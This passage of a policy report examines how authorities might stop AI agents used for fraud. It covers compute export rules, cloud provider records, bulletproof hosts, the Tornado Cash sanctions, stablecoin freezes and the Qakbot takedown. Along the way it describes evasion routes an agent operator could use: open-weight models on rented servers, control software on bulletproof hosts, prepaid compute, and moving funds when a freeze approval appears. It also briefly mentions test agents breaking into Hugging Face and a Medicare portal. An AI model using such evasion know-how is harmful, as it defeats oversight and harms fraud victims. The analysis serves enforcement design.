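The Commerce Department took comments until April 29, 2024, but does not appear to have issued a final rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which was the basis for the training reports and the resellers' duties. An earlier order from January 2021, which calls for identity checks on foreign customers, remained in place, so the department could still revive the identity checks.

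Washington has since paid more attention to keeping computing power from China than to identifying hackers. American law restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company can rent the same chips over the internet. According to the Office of Senator McCormick (2025), the main export control statute does not explicitly address remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Bureau the power to control it. The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, after the debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). At the end of July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described the bill as still moving through Congress. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy institute, argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

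Two House members introduced a milder bill in June. It would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (*US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*, 2026), whereas the 2024 proposal would have made some reports compulsory.

The US Commerce Department has attached customer checks to chip sales. In January 2026 it began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters must list any intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

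### The rule of November 2026

A much broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center that rents significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers must investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them indirectly.

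The rule applies to the chip rather than to renting it, so it does not depend on the new power that Congress is debating. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the control also covers later transfers and changes of use, even if the chip's current holder took no part in the original sale. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". That threat should matter to any data center that wants to buy more American chips. The Bureau also warns of import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

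The rule is useful for enforcement against large data centers but will seldom apply to someone renting a server for an agent. It measures computing power as "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 chip performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 units. The threshold is 12 million units, or about 758 such chips, across all of a data center's affected customers. A server with eight of these chips accounts for about 1% of that. An operator in a country not under an American arms embargo does not count toward the total.

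### Checking where the chips are

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to make sure advanced chips stay where the government allowed them to go. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip as possible methods.

Location signals rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a challenge to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a reply that arrives after five milliseconds proves the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

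The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions, but never in writing, that they could meet the requirements. Foster's account is believable because timing a signed reply is fairly simple.

Inspections could be easier to defeat. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version of the act that a House committee passed in March calls only for "periodic" audits. A company that knows when the inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. The Commerce Department would choose among the methods and have up to a year after enactment to impose them.

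*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported in July that the bill was expected to be added to the annual defense bill. In mid-November it was still being considered for inclusion, with the final text due in December.

| Measure | What it requires | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal of January 2024 | Identity checks on foreign cloud customers; reports of large training runs | No final rule; the order behind the reports is gone |
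| Remote Access Security Act | Gives Commerce power over remote use of controlled chips | Passed by the House; not yet law |
| Cloud Security Act | Lets providers report suspected misuse voluntarily | Introduced in June |
| Chip Security Act | Checks that exported chips are where they should be | Under negotiation for the defense bill |
| Rule of November 2026 | License for chips in overseas data centers that serve certain foreign companies | In force; comments open until January 19, 2027 |

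Even a perfect location system would not identify an agent's operator. It could show that a chip was in a data center in country B, but investigators would still need the provider there to tell them who had rented it.

### What a provider can see and do

Compute providers record a good deal about their customers to send bills and keep their networks running. Much of this information could help an investigator, but a careful operator can make some of it misleading.

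| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Account details | A name and contact addresses | False documents, a paid stand-in or a stolen account |
| Payments | A card, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet | The card may be stolen or belong to a stand-in |
| Login addresses | Where the customer connected from | Tor or another relay hides the real address |
| Usage | Number of processors, hours and power | Many lawful jobs look the same |
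| Network traffic | Which addresses the server contacted, and when | The agent may send its traffic through other machines |

Traffic records are especially helpful when a victim has kept logs. If a hospital knows which address an attack came from and when, the provider can usually trace the attack to one customer's server, even if that customer gave a false name.

Providers usually can't tell what customers use their computing power for. Customers install their own software, and most of the traffic is encrypted. Providers also promise business customers confidentiality, and some sell sealed hardware that even their own staff can't look into. Training a large model is easier to notice, because thousands of connected processors run at full power for weeks. But an agent that impersonates a bank on the telephone uses computing power in much the same way as the bank's own customer service agent.

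A company that hosts a model and sells its output by the token can see more of what its customers do than one that only rents out processors, because customers have to send it their prompts. It can check that text for signs of fraud, which gives an operator who wants to avoid detection a reason to rent processors and install an open-weight model on them instead.

*From Compute to Coercion*, a paper on hostile acts between states that fall short of force, proposes that providers' duties should depend on how severe the harm is, what the provider knows and how much control it has. This principle is sensible for agents too. A provider that has received three complaints about one server knows enough to act, but a duty to examine every customer's work would require constantly monitoring innocent people.

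A provider can suspend an account in seconds once it decides to act. It should usually copy the server's disk and memory first, because passwords and unfinished conversations held in memory disappear when the machine shuts down. It can then give the copies to investigators under the kinds of orders that followed the Microsoft Ireland case. The provider can do all of this without having understood beforehand what the agent was doing.

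### Why training thresholds miss agents

Running a finished model takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, against six for training. A model with 100 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for each token, therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to generate one token. An agent that generates a billion tokens uses

2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 2 × 10²⁰ operations.

The threshold of 10²⁶ is 500,000 times higher. Long documents in the model's working memory add to the agent's total, but not nearly enough to reach it.

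If each telephone call took 10,000 tokens, the agent could make 100,000 fraudulent calls with a billion tokens. An operator who used a billion tokens every day would need about 1,370 years to reach the threshold.

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. The EU's figure of 10²⁵ operations is still 50,000 times the agent's total, and a threshold low enough to include the agent, 2 × 10²⁰, would also cover training runs of a size already common in 2018. The American proposal also defined training as a process by which a model learns from data, so running an agent would not count, however many operations it took.

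The proposal's identity checks had no such threshold. They would have applied to a foreign operator who rented even a single server from an American provider or its reseller. For locating agents, these checks were much more valuable than the training reports, though the reports attracted a lot of attention from people worried about advanced AI.

### What one server costs

A server with eight H200 processors has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, just enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter and leave some working memory. Many such models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so 100 billion active parameters is a generous assumption.

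Rental prices vary between providers and change often. At $3 per processor-hour, a round figure in the range that providers have charged for this class of chip, the cost is:

- 8 × $3 = $24 an hour
- $24 × 24 = $576 a day
- $24 × 730 = $17,520 a month

Together, the eight processors can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations per second. At only a tenth of that rate, the agent would generate its billion tokens in about 35 hours for less than $850, or under one cent per telephone call before phone charges. Even at twice the rental price, one successful theft of somebody's savings could pay for the whole campaign.

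The bill is also too small to attract attention, since plenty of startups and university groups spend $17,520 a month on computing. A provider that investigated only its biggest customers would miss this one.

### Hosts that refuse to cooperate

Customer checks depend on providers being willing to obey the law, and some are not. So-called bulletproof hosts rent servers to criminals and promise to ignore complaints, so requiring them to record their customers' names would achieve little. In 2025 the United States and its allies imposed sanctions on three Russian bulletproof hosts. The sanctions freeze a host's assets and forbid people and businesses in those countries to deal with it, so it should lose data center space, network connections and payment services.

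The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers on February 11, 2025, for renting servers to the ransomware gang LockBit. Within days, Dutch police took 127 of its servers offline in Amsterdam. The location of the servers mattered more than the sanctions in this case, because Zservers was run from Siberia but kept servers in a country whose police were willing to seize them.

The US Treasury sanctioned Aeza, a hosting company based in St. Petersburg, on July 1, 2025, along with several of its managers and a British subsidiary. Within about three weeks, Aeza had begun moving its network addresses to Hypercore, another company registered in Britain. The United States and Britain took much longer to prove the connection, and sanctioned Hypercore on November 19, 141 days after the first action against Aeza.

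The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, also from St. Petersburg, on the same day in November. Its group included a data center business in Russia, where no Western police force could seize the machines. There is little public evidence of how much business it lost afterward. The sanctions probably made it harder for Media Land to buy foreign services and for careful customers to pay it, but they did not give anyone the power to switch off its servers.

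The three cases resemble the pursuit of Datalink's websites in Canada. Each new measure delayed the host and cost it money, but a host beyond the authorities' reach could start again under another name. Sanctions worked best alongside physical seizure, or when respectable businesses that the host relied on had to stop dealing with it.

An AI agent's operator could keep only part of the agent on such a host. The controlling software needs very little computing power and would run on one of the host's ordinary servers. The model needs expensive processors, which American export controls make harder to get in Russia, so the operator might rent those from a law-abiding provider elsewhere. That provider could cut off the model even though nobody could reach the controlling software, but the provider's login records might lead only to the bulletproof host.

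### How useful is compute as a hook?

The best argument for enforcing the law through suppliers of computing power is that much of the industry is concentrated and hard to hide. Nvidia designs most of the processors used for advanced AI, and a few American companies rent out a large share of the world's cloud computing. Their data centers are large and use a lot of electricity. The companies cannot quickly move them to another country, and they have valuable businesses to protect.

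Governments have far more influence over large training runs than over agents, because a developer that needs tens of thousands of processors has few places to get them. An operator who needs eight can choose among many small providers, including foreign companies that the 2024 proposal would not have covered. Some of these companies rent spare capacity from others, so an investigator may have to go through several resellers to find the one that dealt with the operator, and poor records at any one of them can end the search.

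Stolen accounts are even harder to deal with, because even a customer check that worked perfectly identifies only the account's owner, who is another victim. Criminals already use stolen cloud passwords to run AI models at other people's expense. The customer whose machines the agents used in the Hugging Face attack was in a similar position. Alerts about sudden changes in spending or login location would help more here than stricter checks at sign-up.

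Operators can also buy their own hardware. An eight-processor server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is too much for most petty criminals but not for an organized gang. Smaller open-weight models run on a good desktop computer. They may be less capable, but a fraud script does not require the best model, and small models keep improving. Someone who runs one at home has an electricity supplier and an internet provider, but no compute provider to check their identity or close their account. Decentralized computing markets create a similar problem by spreading the work over many owners' machines.

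A rule meant for agents would therefore have to apply to small rentals. Banks check the identity of ordinary customers as well as wealthy ones, and compute providers could do the same for anyone who rents an advanced processor. This would burden students, researchers and small providers, and give governments another list of people to watch. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that interventions further upstream tend to be blunter, and checking everyone who rents a processor would be a good example. Having each provider keep its own records, and release them only under a court order, would reduce the danger of surveillance.

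Customer checks would help in a case like the invented one. If the providers in B and C had checked their customer, their records might have been the first evidence pointing to country D. Those records might instead have contained only the name of a paid stand-in, but the police in E could still have questioned that person with B's help.

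## Tornado Cash and the power to block payments

The operator in the invented bank fraud pays the compute providers in B and C in stablecoins, and will probably want to move the victims' savings the same way. If authorities could block those payments, they might deprive the operator of both the servers and the proceeds without knowing the operator's name. Their ability to block payments depends on who controls the payment system. The hardest test of that ability so far involved Tornado Cash, a program that mixes users' cryptocurrency and that nobody can alter, not even its developers.

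### How Tornado Cash works

Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a blockchain. A blockchain is a public ledger that many independent computers maintain, and anyone can read every transfer on Ethereum's. The ledger shows account addresses instead of names, but anyone who connects an address to a person can follow that person's other payments.

A mixer hides the link between the address that sends funds and the address that receives them. The user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 or 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a shared pool, along with a scrambled version of a secret number. Later the user withdraws the same amount to a new address by submitting a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they know the secret behind one of the unclaimed deposits without revealing which one. An observer knows only that the money came from one of the unclaimed deposits of that size, so the mixer offers much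 less protection when there are nine of them than when there are a thousand.

A new address has no ether to pay the network's fee, and sending it some from the old address would reveal the link between them. Most users therefore use a relayer, who submits the withdrawal, pays the fee and keeps a small share of the withdrawn funds.

The pools are smart contracts, programs that run automatically on the blockchain. The developers could change them at first, but gave up that power in 2020 in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, as the federal judge Don Willett (2024) explained in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. Holders of a token called TORN can vote on some optional features, but not on the pools.

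### The sanctions and the ruling against them

On August 8, 2022, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that runs sanctions, blacklisted the Tornado Cash website and dozens of its smart contracts, barring Americans from dealing with them. OFAC's main concern was the Lazarus Group, North Korean hackers who had laundered stolen cryptocurrency through Tornado Cash.

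The Treasury said Tornado Cash had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019. That figure seems to count nearly all the money deposited. The quarterly figures in *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, an audit by the blockchain data seller Bitquery, add up to about $7.4 billion in deposits on Ethereum by the end of June 2022. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) cites an estimate that about 70% of the volume before the sanctions was not illicit.

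Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine because he feared Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. A Texas court ruled for the Treasury in August 2023, but an appeals court reversed that decision on November 26, 2024.

The sanctions statute lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that owners can normally keep others out. Since nobody can keep anyone out of the pools, he concluded that they are not property. He pointed out that the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money under the sanctions.

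The Treasury replied by citing its regulations, which count contracts and services of any kind as property, but Willett answered that these too must be things somebody can own. The Treasury also compared the pools to a copyright that earns its owner money. Willett found that the fees came not from the pools but from an optional register of relayers, which the developers could still change.

The ruling protects code that nobody controls, but not relayers, developers or the parts of Tornado Cash that somebody can still switch off. Most AI agents would not benefit from it, because somebody owns the machines they run on and opened the accounts they use.

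OFAC (2025) took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on March 21, 2025, but kept one individual's property blocked. That individual is the developer Roman Semenov, according to a notice from the DeFi Education Fund, an industry advocacy group (*Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*). In April, the Texas judge ruled that the sanctions had been unlawful and barred the government from enforcing them (MLex, *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules*, 2025).

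### Three developers in three countries

What happened to the three main developers depended largely on where they were. The United States has indicted and sanctioned Semenov, a Russian, but has not been able to bring him to court because neither American nor Dutch police have caught him.

Roman Storm, a founder of Tornado Cash, lives in the United States. In August 2025, after a four-week trial in New York, a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The business moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Tornado Cash Founder Roman Storm Knowingly Operated a Money Transmitting Business*. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. Prosecutors want to retry him on those charges, and the judge has moved the retrial to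 April 26, 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). She has not yet ruled on his request for an acquittal.

Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, a Russian living near Amsterdam, two days after the sanctions. In May 2024 a court sentenced him to five years and four months in prison for laundering more than $2 billion, according to Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024). A court later let him leave prison while he appealed, according to Cointelegraph's *Tornado Cash dev gets Dutch court nod to leave prison amid appeal*. L33tz's *Pertsev Appeal* reports that his lawyers have demanded details of the tracing software behind the prosecution's evidence. The appeal was still being debated at a Dutch industry conference in 2026, according to DeFi Education Fund's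 *Can Code Commit a Crime?*. The appeal court does not appear to have ruled.

In the American sanctions case, the court held that the Treasury could not sanction the pools because nobody could alter them. The Dutch judges, however, thought the same fact did not excuse Pertsev, because he and his colleagues had designed the tool to work that way. An operator who deliberately builds an agent that even they cannot stop could face the same argument.

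### What gave way after the sanctions

Use of Tornado Cash fell sharply, although its pools kept working as before. Estimates of the drop vary, partly because researchers measured different things over different periods. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimated that transactions fell by about 72%. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) reports a fall of 83% in daily deposits, and Wu and Bear report a fall of 97% in daily transactions.

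In *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) compared three blockchains and found drops of more than 90% on each within a month. Two of them had weaker ties to American companies than Ethereum did. The researchers suggest that the sanctions still had an effect there because the same popular wallets (programs for holding and sending cryptocurrency) work on all three.

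| Part of the system | Who could act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pools | Nobody | Kept running unchanged |
| Website and published code | Hosting companies | The main site went offline; GitHub removed the code, then restored it |
| Relayers | Each relayer | Seven of the ten largest never returned |
| Wallets and connection services | The companies behind them | Many displayed warnings or blocked access |
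| Adding transactions to the blockchain | Miners, later "block builders" | Some refused; others carried on |
| Exchanges | Each exchange | Many refused or investigated money from the mixer |
| Developers | The developers, under threat of prison | Stopped work on it after the arrests |

Brownworth and colleagues found that cooperation with the sanctions was strongest among the people closest to users and weakened with distance from the transaction. Block builders, who choose which transactions go into the next batch on Ethereum, did not collectively shut Tornado Cash out. After the Texas court sided with the Treasury in 2023, several large builders began refusing Tornado Cash transactions, and two others then produced more than half of the blocks that still included them. These two earned lower fees on those blocks than on others, so they were probably acting on principle. The system therefore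 came to depend on a few businesses, even though its designers had intended it to resist censorship.

The sanctions were much less effective against thieves. Between August 9 and October 1, 2022, 487 addresses still deposited about $62.6 million. Wu and Bear found that the share of depositors whose money came from exchanges, which usually check their customers, fell from about 14% to under 3%. They also cite a finding that attackers used Tornado Cash in 78% of security incidents on Ethereum up to mid-2025. Many lawful users seem to have moved to Railgun, a rival that checks deposits against lists of suspicious addresses.

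Brownworth and colleagues found that all but the largest Tornado Cash pools later held more money than before the sanctions, so the service remained usable. Having fewer users should still have made the remaining thieves easier to trace.

Researchers also disagree about whether use of the mixer recovered after the delisting. Cristodaro and colleagues, whose data end in June 2025, found no recovery, but Bitquery found that deposits on Ethereum rose 69% in April 2025 and eventually reached a record. The early increase was easy to miss because there were only 77 deposits a day in the first half of 2025, under a third of the roughly 247 a day in spring 2022. Bitquery's longer series makes it hard to argue that the sanctions did permanent damage. However, about a third fewer people now use the mixer, and the hundred largest depositors supply 42% of the money, up from 24%.

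Some of those large depositors are thieves. On July 23, 2026, whoever robbed the trading platform Drift put $44 million through the mixer in under two hours, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says*.

### How an AI agent can pay

An agent's operator can choose among payment systems that differ a great deal in how much control anyone has over them.

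| Means of payment | Who can block it | What they know about the payer |
|---|---|---|
| Card or bank transfer | The payer's bank, the card network, the recipient's bank | Usually a verified name and address |
| Stablecoin with a freeze function | The issuer | The wallet address; a name only if the holder is a direct customer |
| Bitcoin or ether | Nobody can freeze a balance; exchanges and merchants can refuse it | The address and its past payments |

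Card payments are the easiest to stop. Banks and card networks already check payments for fraud, can refuse one in seconds, and can drop a merchant. They sometimes do this without a court order. In December 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks after it published American diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks said this cost it 95% of its revenue.

To block a payment in bitcoin or ether, the authorities have to find someone at either end of it. They can seize the owner's digital keys or order an exchange not to convert the money. Payments are harder to block when a compute provider accepts bitcoin directly, because the operator never has to convert it.

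### How an issuer freezes a stablecoin

A stablecoin is a smart contract that records how many tokens each address holds. The two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, kept the power to freeze a wallet by adding its address to a blacklist inside the contract, which then rejects any transfer from that address. The tokens remain visible in the wallet, but the holder cannot spend them. Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones to a victim.

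Issuers can freeze funds quickly, but holders sometimes move them first. Tether requires several people to approve a freeze, and anyone watching the blockchain can see the first approval. The compliance company AMLBot estimated in 2025 that holders had moved about $78 million between the first approval and the freeze taking effect. An agent could easily watch for such an approval and move its money at once.

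Tether often freezes tokens when police ask, while Circle generally waits until it is legally obliged to. AMLBot counted about $3.3 billion in tokens frozen by Tether between 2023 and 2025, against about $109 million for Circle. By February 2026, Tether said it had frozen $4.2 billion since it began, equal to a little over 2% of its tokens then in circulation. But when OFAC blacklisted Tornado Cash, Circle froze about $75,000 at the listed addresses, while Tether did not freeze them and said that no American authority had asked it to.

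### What the GENIUS Act requires

The US GENIUS Act became law on July 18, 2025, and takes effect by January 18, 2027. It requires companies that issue stablecoins in the United States to back every token with safe assets, such as dollars or short-term government debt, and to follow the anti-money-laundering rules for financial institutions.

It also makes freezing, already a common practice among issuers, a legal duty. An issuer must be technically able to block, freeze and reject transactions that break the law, and must comply with "lawful orders" to do so. Such an order must come from a federal court or agency, identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision, and be open to review or appeal. An American issuer could not meet this requirement if its token's contract were as unalterable as Tornado Cash's pools.

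Tether has its headquarters in El Salvador, so American courts might struggle to compel it directly. The Act addresses this by barring American exchanges from offering a foreign issuer's token unless the issuer can comply with lawful orders and does so. India's central bank also used market access to put pressure on Mastercard.

The Act does not give foreign police the same power. In the invented fraud, the police in E have the address of the operator's wallet. They could ask the issuer to freeze it voluntarily, which might take hours, or ask the United States to obtain an order, which might take months.

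Issuers must also identify their customers, but this requirement covers only people with accounts at the issuer, not someone who receives tokens from another wallet. A freeze can therefore block an operator's money without revealing who the operator is.

### Payment protocols for agents

Payment companies have begun to design systems for agents that shop and pay on somebody's behalf. Most of these systems tie the agent to a known customer.

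Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, relies on "mandates", which are digitally signed records of what the user allowed the agent to buy and what it put in the basket. In a dispute, the merchant can use them to show what the user authorized. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent signs its requests with a key so that the merchant can check that Visa has approved the agent. The agent can also pass on details that help the merchant recognize the customer. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token for a particular agent, so the bank can cut off the agent without canceling the customer's card.

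These records would be excellent evidence for an investigator. A merchant may not learn the customer's full identity, but the bank that issued the card has it.

x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025, is quite different. The agent asks a website for something, the site answers with a price, and the agent signs a stablecoin transfer and receives what it asked for. It doesn't need an account. The payment carries a wallet address and a signature but no name, which makes x402 convenient for small purchases between programs and attractive to anyone who wants to stay anonymous. The issuer can still freeze the wallet if the agent pays in a token such as Circle's.

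Operators who want to hide will avoid the protocols that carry good identity data, so those protocols will mostly help in cases involving lawful agents or stolen cards.

### Can authorities starve an agent of computing power?

Every agent runs on processors that somebody has to pay for. If the payment passes through a bank or stablecoin issuer that can refuse it, the authorities could in principle stop the agent without finding its operator or its servers. This is appealing because it would work even if the agent kept moving between countries, as long as it used the same money.

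Freezing a wallet would stop some agents. The eight-processor server in the earlier example costs $576 a day. If the operator keeps only enough money for a few days in one wallet and the provider charges daily, freezing that wallet would stop the server within the week.

But an operator can pay in advance. A credit of $50,000 with the provider would keep the server running for almost 87 days after a freeze, because the money has already left the wallet. Only the provider could cancel the credit, and an authority that could persuade it to do so could ask it to close the account instead. Many providers also bill at the end of the month, so an operator who does not intend to pay can get several weeks of computing.

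A fraud may take less time than that. The 100,000 telephone calls in the earlier example would take about 35 hours of computing, so the agent could finish before the first victim's bank had traced the money.

The argument fails entirely when accounts are stolen, because someone else is billed. In the Hugging Face attack, freezing the card of Modal's customer would have punished the wrong person.

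Operators often pay for their agents with unrelated income. OpenAI paid for the agents that got into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and those agents had no wallet that anyone could freeze. To cut off their funding, a government would have had to block OpenAI's own payments, a far more drastic step than ordering the company to stop a test. Even a petty criminal can pay from another wallet or a friend's card, unless the authorities know about those too.

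Blocking payments is therefore better at keeping an operator from spending the proceeds than at shutting the agent down. Running the server takes very little money, but the victims' savings are a much larger sum and usually have to pass through a bank, an issuer or an exchange before a fraudster can spend them. Payment records may also help identify the operator, because an exchange that sold them the first tokens may have a copy of their passport.

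### Wrongful freezes

The power to block payments within minutes can harm the wrong person just as quickly. Someone may have accepted stolen tokens in good faith, or share an exchange's wallet with a thief. Nobody can refuse an incoming transfer on Ethereum, and after the Tornado Cash sanctions a prankster sent small amounts through the mixer to celebrities' wallets. Willett noted that such transfers could make people liable without their knowledge or consent.

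Users whose money was stuck in the pools had to apply to OFAC for a license to withdraw it. The six who sued eventually won, more than two and a half years after the sanctions began. In April 2013, Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Visa's local partner to resume handling donations to WikiLeaks, more than two years after the blockade started, and few small businesses could wait as long as either case took.

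Bank customers can usually complain to a regulator or ombudsman as well as go to court. Stablecoin holders have fewer options, since most have no account with the issuer and the issuer's terms give it wide discretion. In 2025 a Texas company, Riverstone Consultancy, sued Tether in New York for freezing $44.7 million of its tokens at the request of Bulgarian police. The company argued that the police should have used mutual legal assistance. That process would have given the company more protection, but it would also have given a thief months to move the money.

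The GENIUS Act helps only partly. It requires a way for holders to seek review of a lawful order, but an issuer's voluntary freeze after a phone call from the police is not such an order.

A reasonable compromise would let issuers freeze tokens immediately at the request of police in any country, but require them to unfreeze the tokens after about a week unless a court confirmed the freeze. Even a week-long freeze could harm a business whose agents buy their own computing power, since its servers might shut down before it found a lawyer. Authorities that make careless requests should therefore have to pay for the damage.

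## The Qakbot takedown and action on the machines themselves

Freezing an operator's money leaves the software running. If the operator is also out of reach, police can still try to remove the software from the machines. They have done this several times with botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control without the owners' knowledge. Qakbot is probably the closest precedent for stopping a distributed agent without its operator's help, because it ran on hundreds of thousands of other people's computers in many countries.

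### How the FBI took over the botnet

Qakbot's operators sold access to infected computers to ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment. An FBI agent's affidavit, released by the Justice Department (2023), cites records of fees the operators earned on about $58 million in ransoms between October 2021 and April 2023.

The infected computers received commands from the operators' servers through other infected machines that worked as relays. Each computer tried to contact these relays every one to four minutes. The relays passed messages to servers the operators rented outside the United States, and one server at the top controlled the whole botnet. The FBI had gained access to some of the operators' own computers and knew their encryption keys.

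The operation began on August 25, 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Resources for Victims of the Qakbot Malware*. The affidavit sets out the plan:

1. The FBI would use Qakbot's own commands and keys to install a new module on the relays, which would lock the operators out.
2. It would tell the relays to send their traffic to an FBI server.
3. When an infected computer next checked in, the FBI server would tell it to download a program that removed Qakbot.

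The Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* lists actions in the United States, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain, Romania and Latvia, and the seizure of more than $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. Court orders also allowed American authorities to seize servers that controlled the botnet. A photograph published by Krebs on Security (2023), a security news site, shows Dutch police in a data center with servers tied to the botnet.

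The figure of 700,000 infected computers, cited in nearly every account, covers the whole period from September 2022 to mid-June 2023. About 200,000 of them were in the United States and still appeared to be infected in June. The FBI may have cleaned far fewer, since Krebs on Security wrote of "tens of thousands". The removal program did not remove ransomware or other malicious software that Qakbot had already installed.

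### The operators carried on

Qakbot was back within four months. In December 2023, Microsoft detected a small email campaign that carried a new version of it.

In May 2025, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Rustam Gallyamov, a 48-year-old Russian living in Moscow. They accuse him of developing Qakbot from 2008 and leading the group behind it. According to the Justice Department's *Russian National and Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted*, he and his partners stopped relying on a botnet after the takedown and instead tricked employees into giving them access to company systems, most recently in January 2025. He was not in custody, and Russia does not extradite its citizens.

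The authorities had more success with his money. They seized more cryptocurrency in April 2025 and sued to keep all they had seized, by then worth over $24 million. Most of the increase in value since 2023 came from the rising price of bitcoin.

The operators therefore lost their network and some of their savings in the takedown, but they stayed in business. The takedown may still have been worth the effort. In *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime*, Wilde and Landi (2024) conclude that such operations can hold criminals back at least temporarily and probably spare many potential victims. European officials who helped take down Emotet, another botnet, in 2021 told them that they had expected it to return within months. It took almost a year, and the officials said they "considered that success."

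### One warrant for many districts

American judges can normally authorize searches only in their own federal district, and there are 94 districts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024), the Justice Department argued in 2013 that a large botnet investigation could require action in all 94, and that coordinating that many simultaneous warrants would be impossible in practice.

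In 2015, the FBI seized a child abuse website's server in North Carolina, kept the site running for two weeks, and used software to identify more than 1,300 visitors. Wilde and Landi report that some defendants successfully argued that the warrant did not cover computers outside the district where the judge had issued it.

Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let one judge authorize remote searches in any number of districts. The judge can do this when somebody has hidden a computer's location by technical means, or when hackers have damaged computers in at least five districts. The Qakbot affidavit relied on the damage provision and named ten districts.

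The warrant gave the FBI 14 days and did not allow it to collect the contents of anyone's communications. The FBI also asked to delay telling the owners of the infected computers for 30 days, because news of the search would probably reach the botnet's operators. Notice to owners can be quite limited. In other botnet cases, prosecutors have posted an announcement on the FBI's website and asked internet providers to alert affected customers.

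Some people object to the police entering the owners' computers at all, because the owners were victims. Lawfare quotes the legal scholar James Dempsey, who wrote about an earlier operation that the government had "crossed a Rubicon" by deleting software from the computers of people not suspected of any wrongdoing. The objection is reasonable, although most owners would presumably want Qakbot removed. Authorities can sometimes use a narrower method. When the Justice Department disrupted Cyclops Blink, a botnet it attributed to Russian military intelligence, it disabled the devices used to control the botnet and did not need to enter the thousands of other infected devices.

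### Did the FBI act in other countries?

The Qakbot warrant covered only computers in the United States. But the affidavit submitted to the judge stated that victims' computers "throughout the world" would download the FBI's file, and the Justice Department later confirmed that its servers had sent the instruction to machines in the United States "and elsewhere".

An American judge could not have authorized the foreign part of the operation. Daskal (2020), in *Transnational Government Hacking*, explains that American judges cannot issue a warrant for a device known to be abroad, and that investigators are generally expected to ask the other country for help. The six partner countries could act under their own laws. Britain and France, for example, had both expanded police hacking powers in 2016. But infections extended beyond those countries, and the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit security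 group, sent data on past infections to 201 national response teams. The published warrant does not explain what permission, if any, the FBI had for computers in countries that took no part.

Whether the FBI needed another state's permission depends on where the action took place. *Cross-border unilateral investigations*, a Leiden University text, applies the rule from the 1927 Lotus case to digital investigations, so police need the other state's permission or a treaty. But the judges in that case were thinking of officers who crossed a border, and the FBI's staff could carry out the whole operation from Los Angeles.

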